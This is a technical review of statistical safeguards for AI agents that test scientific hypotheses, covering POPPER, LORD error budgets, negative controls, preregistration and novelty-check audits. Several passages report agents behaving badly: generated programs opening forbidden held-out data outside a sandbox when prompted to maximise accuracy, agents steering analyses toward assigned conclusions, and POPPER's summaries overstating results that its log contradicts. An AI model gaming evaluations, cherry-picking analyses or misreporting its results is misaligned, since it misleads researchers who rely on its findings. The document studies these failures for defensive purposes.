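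Each e-value must average at most 1 given all the data used so far. This is why the design agent sees column descriptions (and, in the published prompts, one example row per table) instead of the full data. Jin adds that the system must not reuse data.

But POPPER ran all four of its tests for the gene GRAP2 on the same table of gene activity in human tissues:

| Test of GRAP2 and IL2 | P-value | Running product |
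| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation across tissues | 0.031 | 2.84 |
| Whether the two genes are active in the same tissues | 0.183 | 3.32 |
| Correlation after adjusting for a reference gene | 0.028 | 9.91 |
| Correlation compared with that of random genes | 0.056 | 20.94 |

Three of these tests measure nearly the same correlation, and that correlation alone gives an e-value of only 2.84. The design agent's instructions forbid redundant tests but allow it to reuse data, and the agent judged each of these tests different enough. The reference answers list GRAP2 as a true regulator of IL2, so the benchmark counts this run as a success.

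Repeating a test can push the false-positive rate above the intended limit, depending on the threshold and the number of repeats. Suppose the system unknowingly runs the same test five times. The product reaches 10 whenever the p-value is below 0.0995, so the false-positive rate is just under 10%. With six repeats it rises to 11.6%. At the stricter threshold of 20, five repeats give 7.5% instead of the intended 5%. The example in the documentation for the released software, *POPPER* by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), uses a 10% error rate and at most five tests, so users who choose a stricter error rate or more tests have less protection against repetition.

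A language model may also have been trained on information about the dataset. Huang and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, an agent could choose tests because its training data included their significant results. They recommend using datasets that are unlikely to be in the training data. This advice is hard to follow in genetics, where the largest resources are public and thousands of papers discuss them.

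The execution agent can also let the data influence its analysis. Before the decisive LCP2 test, it printed the gene's activity in all 54 tissues in descending order, and only then chose blood, spleen and a line of lymphocytes as the three immune tissues. These choices are sensible, but nothing prevented it from making less sensible ones. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, object to this flexibility in AI data analysis because agents can easily produce many plausible analyses and keep the favourable ones. POPPER partly addresses the objection by counting unsuccessful tests against the hypothesis, but it doesn't count alternative analyses that an agent considers within a test.

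**Optional stopping** requires that the decision to stop depend only on the results so far. POPPER meets this condition within a run because it stops when the product reaches the threshold or the tests run out. A user can still violate it by discarding disappointing runs and starting again from 1. Dropping failed tests can have the same effect if the agent tends to give up on analyses that are going badly.

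### Error rates on shuffled data

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections. One contained 86 true hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, covering sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and the study of science. The other contained 20 true hypotheses, drawn from the CRISPR screens, about which genes regulate IL2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signalling protein. POPPER tested these using 22 tables with about 85 million records.

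To measure false positives, the team needed hypotheses that were certainly false. They made them by randomly shuffling columns of the data, which breaks the link between, say, a gene's name and its activity. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a permitted error rate of 10%, and allowed three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the gene tasks. The results are averages of five runs:

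| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench / IL2 / interferon | Power: DiscoveryBench / IL2 / interferon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POPPER | 10.3% / 8.2% / 8.5% | 64% / 58% / 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% / 34.0% / 30.0% | 61% / 90% / 72% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% / 26.4% / 17.3% | 74% / 80% / 65% |
| Likelihoods estimated by the model | 15.2% / 1.6% / 18.0% | 43% / 19% / 36% |
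| Self-Refine, which revises its own code | 11.7% / 10.0% / 6.7% | 48% / 18% / 7% |
| ReAct | 7.8% / 0% / 0% | 38% / 1% / 2% |

POPPER had by far the best power among the methods that kept their rate of false claims close to 10%. ReAct made few false claims about genes mainly because it rarely validated any hypothesis. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, found more true hypotheses than POPPER but made two to three times as many false claims. It assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance, and neither is true of the tests POPPER's agents run.

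POPPER's error rates are less reassuring than they look, because they are roughly four to ten times the 1.0–1.8% that independent, valid tests would produce. The agents must therefore have broken the assumptions of independence and validity fairly often. The conservative conversion mostly compensated for this, but not with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the error rate was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the IL2 task. OpenAI's o1 had much lower error rates, 9.1% and 3.1%, though its power on the IL2 task was only 34%. These models all date from 2024, and current ones may well satisfy the assumptions more often.

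Shuffling also removes some of the problems that POPPER would face in practice. It destroys the correlations that mixtures of cells create in real data, so the experiment can't measure how often they would mislead POPPER. It also can't measure the effect of prior knowledge, because a model's memory of the real data doesn't help with a shuffled copy. Some errors can still occur, probably including the one with RAB39A, because shuffling moves a table's very large scores to other genes without making them smaller.

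The power figures have a related weakness. The true hypotheses concern genes that affect immune cells, and many of POPPER's tests check whether a gene is linked to the immune system in some way. A harder and more useful experiment would include immune genes that had no effect on IL2 in the CRISPR screens. If POPPER also validated most of the hypotheses about those genes, it would be detecting immune genes rather than regulators of IL2.

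These error rates also apply to each hypothesis separately, not to a whole list of validated ones.

### What went wrong in failed runs

The team used o1 to classify 128 runs that reached the wrong conclusion, and people agreed with its labels in 93% of the 30 cases they checked. The most common problems were:

- misinterpreting a p-value or its context (35.9%)
- choosing tests that were too weak or uninformative (28.1%)
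- choosing tests that broke the implication assumption (17.2%)
- implementing a test incorrectly (8.6%)
- failing to find the relevant data (7.0%)

Only one run contained invented data or results. Most errors therefore came from poor scientific judgement, which is harder to detect automatically than a crash or a made-up number. The analysis covers only runs that reached wrong conclusions, so it would miss the GRAP2 run, which reached the right answer by counting much the same evidence three times.

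### The comparison with experts

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians each tested two IL2 hypotheses with the same data, nine true and nine false in total. They could use the internet and language models for help with code and statistics, but not to look up the hypotheses themselves. The paper calls them PhD-level experts, although one's highest qualification was a master's degree and two described themselves as beginners in hypothesis testing.

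POPPER and the experts each validated six of the nine true hypotheses (66.7%). POPPER's false-positive rate was 11.1% and the experts' was 22.2%, a difference of one hypothesis. The study is too small to establish that they perform equally well, since the 95% confidence interval for six successes out of nine runs from about 30% to 93%. In a summary for general readers, Huang and colleagues state that POPPER validates hypotheses as well as human scientists, without mentioning this uncertainty.

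The difference in speed is much clearer. POPPER finished 9.7 times faster, while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests and writing 3.6 times as much code. This speed is an advantage for a first pass through a long list of hypotheses, even if POPPER's accuracy is somewhat lower.

But the comparison doesn't include the time a scientist would need to check POPPER's work, and reading only its summaries would be risky. In its summary for LCP2, POPPER reports a "strong correlation" with IL2 and "significant physical interactions" with IL2's regulators, but both tests have a p-value of 1.0 in the log. In the first test, the agent saw a shortened list of genes, wrongly concluded that LCP2 and IL2 were missing from the data, and never calculated a correlation.

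## Testing thousands of hypotheses: error budgets, held-out data and negative controls

POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately, so at its 10% setting, 500 false hypotheses could produce up to 50 validations on average. To limit the share of false findings in a whole list, a system needs a threshold that accounts for all its tests.

The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of 1995, a batch correction that needs every p-value before it can start. The user chooses a target false discovery rate, α. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × α / m. It then reports the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

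This doesn't suit an agent that uses each result to choose its next hypothesis. Suppose the target is 5% and the first three p-values are 0.00009, 0.048 and 0.00001. The largest is below its limit of 3 × 0.05 / 3 = 0.05, so all three count as findings. The fourth test then gives 0.32. The limit for the third-smallest p-value drops to 3 × 0.05 / 4 = 0.0375, so the result with p = 0.048 no longer counts as a finding. By then the agent may have built further hypotheses on it.

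### A budget that discoveries refill

Online methods make a final decision as each p-value arrives. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) builds one of them, LORD (levels based on recent discovery), into an architecture for AI systems that test hypotheses. LORD, which Javanmard and Montanari published in 2018, treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds to it.

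The threshold for test number t is:

α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ_(t − τ)

The sum runs over the times τ of all earlier discoveries. W₀ is the starting budget, and α − W₀ is the reward for each discovery. The numbers γ₁, γ₂, … are fixed in advance, add up to 1, and control how quickly the system uses the starting budget and each reward. The standard sequence begins 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099 and keeps decreasing.

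Sargsyan's example is an agent that tries to improve a program for classifying wines. Each hypothesis is that a particular change makes the program more accurate. The target is 5%, the starting budget is 0.005, and the p-values are invented to show the method:

| Test | Proposed change | P-value | Threshold | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | RBF kernel | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
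| 2 | Feature scaling | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | Not significant |
| 3 | Regularization | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | Not significant |
| 5 | Feature selection | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | Not significant |

The first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005 = 0.00027. Test 1 passes and earns a reward of 0.045, so the second threshold is

0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.0535 × 0.045 = 0.00006 + 0.00241 = 0.00247

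Feature scaling has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass at the usual 0.05 but is 19 times this threshold. The third threshold falls to 0.00057 because the last discovery is now two tests back. Test 3 still passes, and the threshold rises again.

Without any discoveries, the threshold would fall to about 0.000002 by test 100 and 0.0000004 by test 500, the number of tests in a full AutoDiscovery run. A p-value of 0.002 passes immediately after a discovery but fails at the start, so it is better to test the most promising hypotheses first.

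Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% described real effects, and averaged the results of 100 runs:

| Method | False discovery rate | Real effects found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed threshold of 0.05 | 40.9% | 64% |
| LORD with a 5% target | 1.1% | 29% |

In a typical run, the fixed threshold gives about 128 true findings and 90 false ones. LORD gives about 58 true findings and, on average, fewer than one false finding. LORD's list is very reliable, but it omits about 70 real effects that the fixed threshold finds.

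Controlling the false discovery rate accounts for roughly two thirds of this loss, and LORD's more conservative one-at-a-time decisions account for the rest. This estimate comes from comparing LORD with Benjamini–Hochberg, which would find about 40% of the real effects under the simulation's assumptions if applied once at the end. A later version, LORD++, gives a larger reward for every discovery after the first and should miss fewer effects.

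### Keeping the test data away from the agent

Software libraries already provided LORD's thresholds, but an agent could ignore them. In Sargsyan's architecture, the controlling program has a single operation for testing a hypothesis. This operation obtains the p-value, calculates the threshold from the record of earlier tests, makes the decision and updates the record, and code that skips the update won't compile.

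Generated code could also make the p-value invalid by training on the data meant for testing. To prevent this, the controlling program writes a fixed Python framework, and the language model fills in only the part that improves the classifier. That part receives the exploration data. The framework then loads the held-out data and runs the statistical test.

Generated code could still open the held-out file, so Sargsyan also built a sandbox in which the file doesn't exist. Sargsyan tested it by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 programs under each of several conditions. One prompt rewarded only accuracy on the held-out data, told the model to load any such data it could find, and gave the file's exact location. Every working program written under this prompt opened the file outside the sandbox, but none succeeded inside it. No program written under an ordinary prompt, which gave the same location,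 tried to open the file.

This is strong evidence for the sandbox, but the released system doesn't yet use it automatically. The sandbox also can't hide data that the model can get elsewhere, such as the wine data, which come with a popular Python library.

The architecture gives each hypothesis its own held-out rows. Otherwise, the agent could learn something about the rows from one result and use it when proposing the next hypothesis. This requires many held-out rows. If a system tests 500 hypotheses on 10,000 held-out rows, each hypothesis gets 20, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Sargsyan mentions an alternative that needs fewer rows, the reusable holdout, which adds noise to the answers so that a system can query the same rows many times.

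### What the proof guarantees

Sargsyan proved LORD's error control in Lean, apparently the first machine-checked proof for an online method of this kind. The proof requires four conditions:

- When there is no real effect, the test produces valid p-values.
- Each threshold depends only on earlier results.
- When there is no real effect, the p-value is independent of everything that came before.
- The thresholds stay within the budget.

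The first condition remains an assumption, although an experiment supports it. The controlling program enforces the second, and the separate held-out rows are meant to provide the third. Further machine-checked proofs cover the fourth, including the effect of rounding in computer arithmetic.

The Lean proof of the full guarantee covers only thresholds that don't depend on earlier discoveries. For LORD with its rewards, Sargsyan proved a weaker guarantee, that the expected number of false findings is at most α times the expected number of findings (a run with no findings is counted as having one). Runs with many findings dominate these averages, so the weaker guarantee gives less protection in runs with few. Javanmard and Montanari's original proof covers the full guarantee with rewards, but it is not machine-checked.

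Error-control procedures such as LORD need valid p-values. On the real wine data, an earlier version of the framework used a t-test that treated 30 overlapping test sets as independent. Three of the five changes had p-values of 0.00004 to 0.00009, small enough to pass even LORD. When Sargsyan checked this kind of test on data with no effect, it produced a p-value below 0.05 in 37% of trials. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random swaps between the two programs would give, did so in 4.9%.

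With the permutation test and separate held-out rows, the same three changes had p-values of 0.125, 0.25 and 1.0, so none passed. But according to Sargsyan, feature scaling does help on these data, so the valid procedure missed a real effect. This test gives a p-value of 0.125 if the two programs disagree on only three wines and the new one is right each time. To pass the last threshold, 0.00017, the new program would have to be right in 13 disagreements out of 13. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the procedure found all three real improvements and rejected both false ones.

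### Duplicates can hide a high error rate

Merging duplicate findings can raise the share that are false. Suppose a system reports 100 findings and five are false, which meets a 5% target for the false discovery rate. If the 95 true findings are versions of only 15 distinct claims and the five false ones are all different, merging the duplicates leaves 20 claims, of which five, or 25%, are false.

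Duplicates may well cluster around true findings, since systems tend to rediscover strong effects. But a chance pattern in one set of rows can also produce ten versions of the same false claim, and merging them lowers the error rate.

LORD makes the problem worse because each discovery, even a repeated one, raises the thresholds for later tests. Suppose an agent knows one strong, real effect and retests a restatement of it before each new hypothesis. With the settings in the table above, each new test then has a threshold of at least 0.0024, so over 1,000 false hypotheses the agent should expect at least two false findings. If it had tested the real effect only once, its thresholds would sum to at most 0.05, and it should expect at most 0.05 false findings. The official error rate stays below 5% in both cases, in the first because the restatements add 1,000 correct entries to the list. After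 merging the restatements, a reader should expect one true claim and at least two false ones.

The best solution is to merge duplicate hypotheses before testing. AutoDiscovery merges them afterwards, and an error rate calculated for the original list no longer applies to the merged one. Keeping the version with the smallest p-value would add a further bias, since it favors p-values that are low by chance.

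### When tests depend on each other

Tests of different hypotheses can depend on each other. Suppose customers in one region happen to leave more often in a particular sample, although the region has no real effect. Thirty hypotheses involving that region might all pass together. The average number of false positives over many samples would be the same as for independent tests, but they would occur in clusters, so an unlucky user could get a list full of them.

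Agreement between dependent results is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a formula for the effective number of results when every pair has the same correlation ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 results are worth about nine independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about ten.

Some corrections based on e-values, the measure of evidence that POPPER uses, remain valid however the tests depend on one another. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on agents that look for patterns in the behavior of other AI models, such as whether an image generator draws too many cats of one color. Without correction, the agents' false discovery rates were 40% or higher. The correction brought them down to around the 10% target, but the agents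 made 36% fewer true discoveries on average, partly because half of the queries were reserved for testing.

Madras and colleagues recovered some of the lost discoveries with their method, DISCO, which adjusts to the number of hypotheses tested instead of a maximum set beforehand. These agents can also get new data by querying the model again. A system that works from a fixed table can't do this, so it could lose more discoveries. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) develops similar methods for hypotheses that a scientist or an agent proposes one after another.

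### What no correction can repair

Correcting for many tests reduces false positives that arise by chance, but it can't remove confounding. With a million rows, the misleading 18-point difference in the OpenHypBench customer example would have a p-value near zero and would pass any threshold.

A correction also can't account for unreported analyses. If an agent tries 20 ways of cleaning the data and submits only the best p-value, LORD counts only one test. Sargsyan's framework fixes the statistical test, which removes some of this freedom, but the language model can still choose a weak baseline that makes any change look like an improvement. Ding and colleagues note more generally that software now calculates p-values automatically but doesn't check whether the test was appropriate.

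*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) measures how much such choices can matter. In the study, agents with different personas analysed the same data to answer the same question. They often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with different ideologies. Most of the agents' reports still passed review, with 86% passing an AI review of their methods and 78% approved by a majority of human experts.

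Fa and Culjak ran a smaller demonstration on vitamin D and depression, using data from a 2017–2018 US health survey. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms and another to find no relationship, both using defensible methods. The first found that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no difference (p = 0.855).

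These results conflict less than they appear to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect. Even so, a reader who saw only one of the reports would probably misjudge how settled the question was.

### Making agents attack their own findings

Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent's data analysis should come with a serious attempt to refute it. The agent would look for other explanations and run checks that should fail if the claim came from confounding, biased selection or an arbitrary choice. Journals would require code that runs, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to break the main claim. In the past, few researchers had time for this, but an agent can produce both the analysis and the attempted refutation with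 almost no human effort.

They regard POPPER as proof that the idea is feasible but consider it insufficient because it only reanalyses existing data. More analysis of the same data can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same pattern. They argue that a claim should remain a hypothesis until an experiment has confirmed it.

The proposal would also reject some true claims, and Fa and Culjak don't measure how many. An agent rewarded for refuting claims can choose its analysis as freely as one rewarded for supporting them. Their second agent was in effect an adversary, and it "refuted" the vitamin D result with an analysis that could hardly detect it. If a claim must pass five independent checks, and each detects a real effect 80% of the time, only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of true claims survive. Reviewers would therefore need to ask whether a failed check had enough power to detect the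 effect.

### Running the whole search where there is nothing to find

A negative control measures false positives directly, by running the procedure on data where the effect is known to be absent. Kamitani and Shirakawa justify this with the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(convincing result if the claim is true) / P(convincing result if the claim is false)

The odds that a claim is true after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A good system makes most true claims look convincing, so the top of the fraction is close to 1 and the bottom largely determines the strength of the evidence. Language models can make almost anything sound convincing, including false claims, which raises the bottom and pushes the ratio towards 1, where the result provides no evidence.

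In their invented example, true claims look convincing 90% of the time. An impressed reader assumes that a false claim would look this good once in a million cases. In fact, the system produces a convincing result for one false claim in 50, and it makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best. The chance of at least one convincing result is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The last column below adds the assumption that 10% of such claims are true to begin with:

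| What the reader takes into account | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Evidence in bits | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the impressive output | 1 in 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 19.8 | 99.999% |
| The system's real tendency | 1 in 50 | 45 | 5.5 | 83% |
| The 20 attempts as well | 33% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 23% |

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the difference between 19.8 and 1.4 bits (about 18.3 using the unrounded values) phantom evidence. Polishing the report can't reduce it, because that adds no information about the world.

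A permutation test measures the chance of a false positive, so nobody has to assume a figure such as one in a million. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue, however, that these tests often cover only the last step of an analysis. Suppose an agent tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and reports the best. Shuffling the data for the chosen analysis alone gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Shuffling the data first and then letting the agent repeat the whole search gives 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Repeating the whole search also avoids having to count the agent's attempts, which is hard when it discards some.

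Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from BLADE. For each dataset, the agent answered a research question 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data with every column shuffled separately. It answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). They also made harmless changes between runs, such as renaming columns or adding an irrelevant variable. A positive conclusion passed if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the two sets of answers overlapped by less than 20%.

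Five datasets passed and six failed. In five of the six failures, the agent's average answer was already on the "no" side, so the shuffled data weren't needed to reject a positive conclusion. In the sixth, on Californian schools, the average was 55.8, a weak yes, but the overlap with the shuffled data was 28%. The control therefore ruled out one of the six datasets with a positive average. It required 200 runs per question, so testing 500 hypotheses this way would take 100,000 runs.

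A conclusion that passes may still be false, because shuffling also removes confounding, as it did in the tests of POPPER. The 20% limit could also discard a real but weak effect in the schools. Rewolinski and colleagues don't know the true answers for these datasets, so they can't say how many real effects their checks reject. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that a harder test excludes more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

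A control can also be too easy to beat. *When AI Does Science* (2025) compared three claims by the AI system Kosmos with results from random sets of genes, and found one well supported, one plausible and one false. But genes that work together tend to vary together, so a related set can stand out from random ones for reasons unrelated to the claim. *CONFIRM* (2026) uses a wider range of controls to test how agents analyse brain scans. Agents should refuse to report 150 of its 489 claims, which have deliberate flaws such as randomly assigned diagnoses or a significant result picked from many uncorrected tests. *CONFIRM* also uses different participants for discovery, replication and final testing.

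Altering the evidence can show whether an agent uses its data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. The researchers then removed the relevant evidence from the files or reversed it. Only 41% of the original answers were correct and also responded properly to both changes. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data but chose it anyway because it had ruled out the other options. Hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93% on ten of the questions.

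### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers have long used preregistration to prevent selective analysis. They publish their plan before collecting the data, so they can't adjust it to get the result they want. This doesn't work well when a language model produces the data, for example by labeling thousands of texts, because researchers can try many prompts in private before registering one.

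In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest registering the full procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet.

They tested this on two tasks in which the claimed effect was absent. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written, when presumably none were AI-written. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. A combination counted as a successful "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

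On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. The next suitable model was xAI's Grok 4.20, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. When they simulated a researcher who chose the most promising hack, at least 60% of the chosen hacks still failed.

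The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because a 53% threshold is easy to reach by chance with only 100 diary pairs. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. In the published results, only 44 of 184 valid combinations (24%) reached the threshold, so about 76% of attempts would fail on the next model even if results on the two models were unrelated. Many of these "hacks" were probably due to chance, though a researcher could still have published them. For the reviews, only about 12% of combinations reached the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over to the next model, so some of those prompts did keep their bias.

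Waiting for the next model seems to lose few true findings. When the team altered the mix of diaries to create real effects of different sizes, tests with the next model confirmed them about as often as repeat tests with the same model. The uncertainty ranges overlapped at every effect size, but that doesn't rule out a small loss. For someone who registered on a random day during the study, the median wait for a new model would have been 10.3 days.

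Thomas and colleagues recommend building this step into AI systems that do research on their own. The step would help when a language model produces the measurements, for instance by turning interview transcripts into a table, but it wouldn't help much with a table of blood tests that an agent has already searched, because a new model would find the same accidental patterns in the same rows.

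## An audit of novelty checks: which generated ideas are already published

Error budgets and negative controls help show whether a finding is real, but not whether someone has already published it. The published version of AutoDiscovery leaves that check to its users. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 17 systems that generate research ideas from papers and found that almost all of them include an automated novelty check. Most of the evidence on how well such checks work comes from systems of this kind.

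The usual check has three steps. A language model turns the idea into search queries, a search engine returns the closest papers, and a model judge reads their titles and abstracts and accepts or rejects the idea. Developers have chosen quite different rules for the last step:

- Si and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared each idea with the ten most relevant papers, one at a time, and rejected it if the judge considered any of them equivalent.
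- The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that also runs experiments and writes papers, searches for up to ten rounds. If its first version hasn't reached a decision by then, it rejects the idea.
- Denario, which Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Denario project*, follows much the same procedure but accepts the idea if repeated searches find nothing relevant.
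- CoI-Agent, which builds ideas from chains of related papers, rejects an idea only if a paper is nearly identical to it.

A novelty check can wrongly accept an idea that is already published or wrongly reject a new one. Earlier studies mostly looked for the first kind of error and found many cases. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the AI Scientist on recommender systems, and it classified all 12 ideas as novel, including e-fold cross-validation, a method that earlier papers had described under that name.

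In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. Gupta and Pruthi had generated most of the documents with Si and colleagues' code. The experts found that 12 of the 50 (24%) had copied or borrowed heavily from earlier papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers agreed. This share may be too high, because the experts were looking for copying and researchers may be quick to recognize their own work. But reviewers who weren't looking for copying had missed at least one clear case.

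To find out which step fails, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. When they gave a model both the copy and its source, it recognized 89% of the copies. When models had to search for the source first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 51% and GPT-4o 69%. If both models judged equally well once they had found the source, Claude's searches found it only about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. Searching is therefore a bigger problem than judging, at least for copies of a single paper.

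### Four test sets with known answers

Measuring the second kind of error requires ideas that are known to be new. Liu, Zhao and colleagues built four test sets, with 1,040 proposals in the main results, and used them to audit seven existing checks and one of their own, ClaimNov:

| Test set | Proposals | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised copies of 95 papers | 380 | Reject, and name the source |
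| Ideas that researchers later published | 400 | Accept |
| Proposals with one contribution that a reviewer disputed | 160 | Name the earlier paper without rejecting the whole proposal |
| New ideas with one known contribution inserted | 100 | Accept, and name the source of the insertion |

The copies come from papers that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, highlighted in 2026. The papers all appeared after March 2026, later than the training data of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model disguised each paper in four ways. The simplest changed "we did" to "we propose", and the most extensive restructured the paper completely, with a different starting point and no specific numbers.

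Each copy has its own pool of up to 20 papers, made up of the source and similar earlier work. The team ran every check with the source in the pool and again without it. This is a strong test because only the source's presence changes, so a check that recognizes the source should change its verdict. A check that rejects everything would catch all 380 copies in the first run but also reject all 380 in the second. A check that treats a shared topic as a match would fail in the same way.

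The later-published ideas came from 3,000 proposals that Sonnet 4.6 generated from 30 highly cited papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each proposal's contributions with papers from before and after March 2026. An idea qualified if no earlier paper had established any of its contributions and a later paper had established at least one. A "later-published" idea may therefore have been published only in part.

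The disputed proposals come from reviews in which a reviewer for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, pointed to an earlier paper. Sonnet 4.6 made the last set by rewriting 100 of the later-published ideas so that each also included the main contribution of an existing paper.

### What the checks accepted and rejected

| Check | Copies caught (of 380) | Still rejected without the source | Later-published ideas rejected | Ideas with an insertion accepted (of 100) |
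| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | 2 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 18 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 29 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 100 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 100 |

Si and colleagues' check has a perfect score in the first column, but the second column shows that it rejected almost everything regardless of source. AutoResearchClaw compares words without using a language model, so it caught only the most lightly disguised copies. ResearchAgent, AI Scientist v2 and ScholarEval had no accept-or-reject rule, so their results depend partly on the rules the auditors added. With the best possible threshold, ScholarEval would have caught 359 copies and rejected 29.5% of the later-published ideas.

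The 96% rejection rate is surprising because Si and colleagues' novelty and feasibility filters together had removed only about 1% of their own proposals. Rejecting an idea after a single match multiplies the judge's mistakes, but this can't explain the whole difference. The audited version compared each idea with five papers. If the comparisons were independent, the judge must have called about 47% of those papers equivalent to the idea, whereas a 1% rejection rate over ten comparisons requires only 0.1%. The audit's newer judge and its pool of closely related papers probably both contributed. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) shows examples where the same check accepted ideas because its judge flagged none of the papers, although some had similar purposes.

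The AI Scientist's check was also stricter in the audit, where it rejected half of the new ideas, than in Beel and colleagues' test, where it accepted all 12 ideas. Beel and colleagues used GPT-4o and a live keyword search that missed relevant papers, while the audit used Sonnet 4.6 and always supplied similar papers. An error rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of check, model and search, and a developer who changes the model needs to measure it again.

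The wording of the prompt can also affect judgments of novelty. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave model judges pairs of ideas, one from a conference paper whose originality reviewers had praised and one from a simple AI generator. One prompt explained that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When the researchers removed that explanation and asked only which idea was novel, OpenAI's GPT-5.4's verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Novelty checks rely on similar models and prompts, although they look for a published match rather than choosing the more novel of two ideas.

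Sternlicht and colleagues also found that showing related papers to the judge helped only some models. One judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but after it was shown a separate paper on each concept, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Similar reasoning could explain some of the rejections in the audit, since many new ideas combine old ones.

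### How ClaimNov grades a claim

ClaimNov tries to avoid this by checking each contribution separately before judging the whole proposal:

1. A small language model extracts one to four claims and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result.
2. An embedding search finds the closest claims of the same type in earlier papers, usually between 10 and 40.
3. The small model grades how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage).
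4. A formula combines the grades into a coverage score for each claim and a novelty score for the proposal.
5. A stronger model, Sonnet 4.6, reads the claims, matches, grades and abstracts. It rejects the proposal only if one paper has substantially the same problem and approach.

The formula first converts each grade to a number e from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. It then sorts the matches from best to worst and gives each half the weight of the one before:

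coverage = Σ 0.5^(i − 1) × eᵢ / Σ 0.5^(i − 1)

Suppose ClaimNov compares "VAV1 regulates IL2 production" with ten earlier claims. It grades the closest three 4, 3 and 2, and the other seven 1. The values of e are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and seven zeros, so:

coverage = (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.002) = 1.0625 / 1.998 = 0.53

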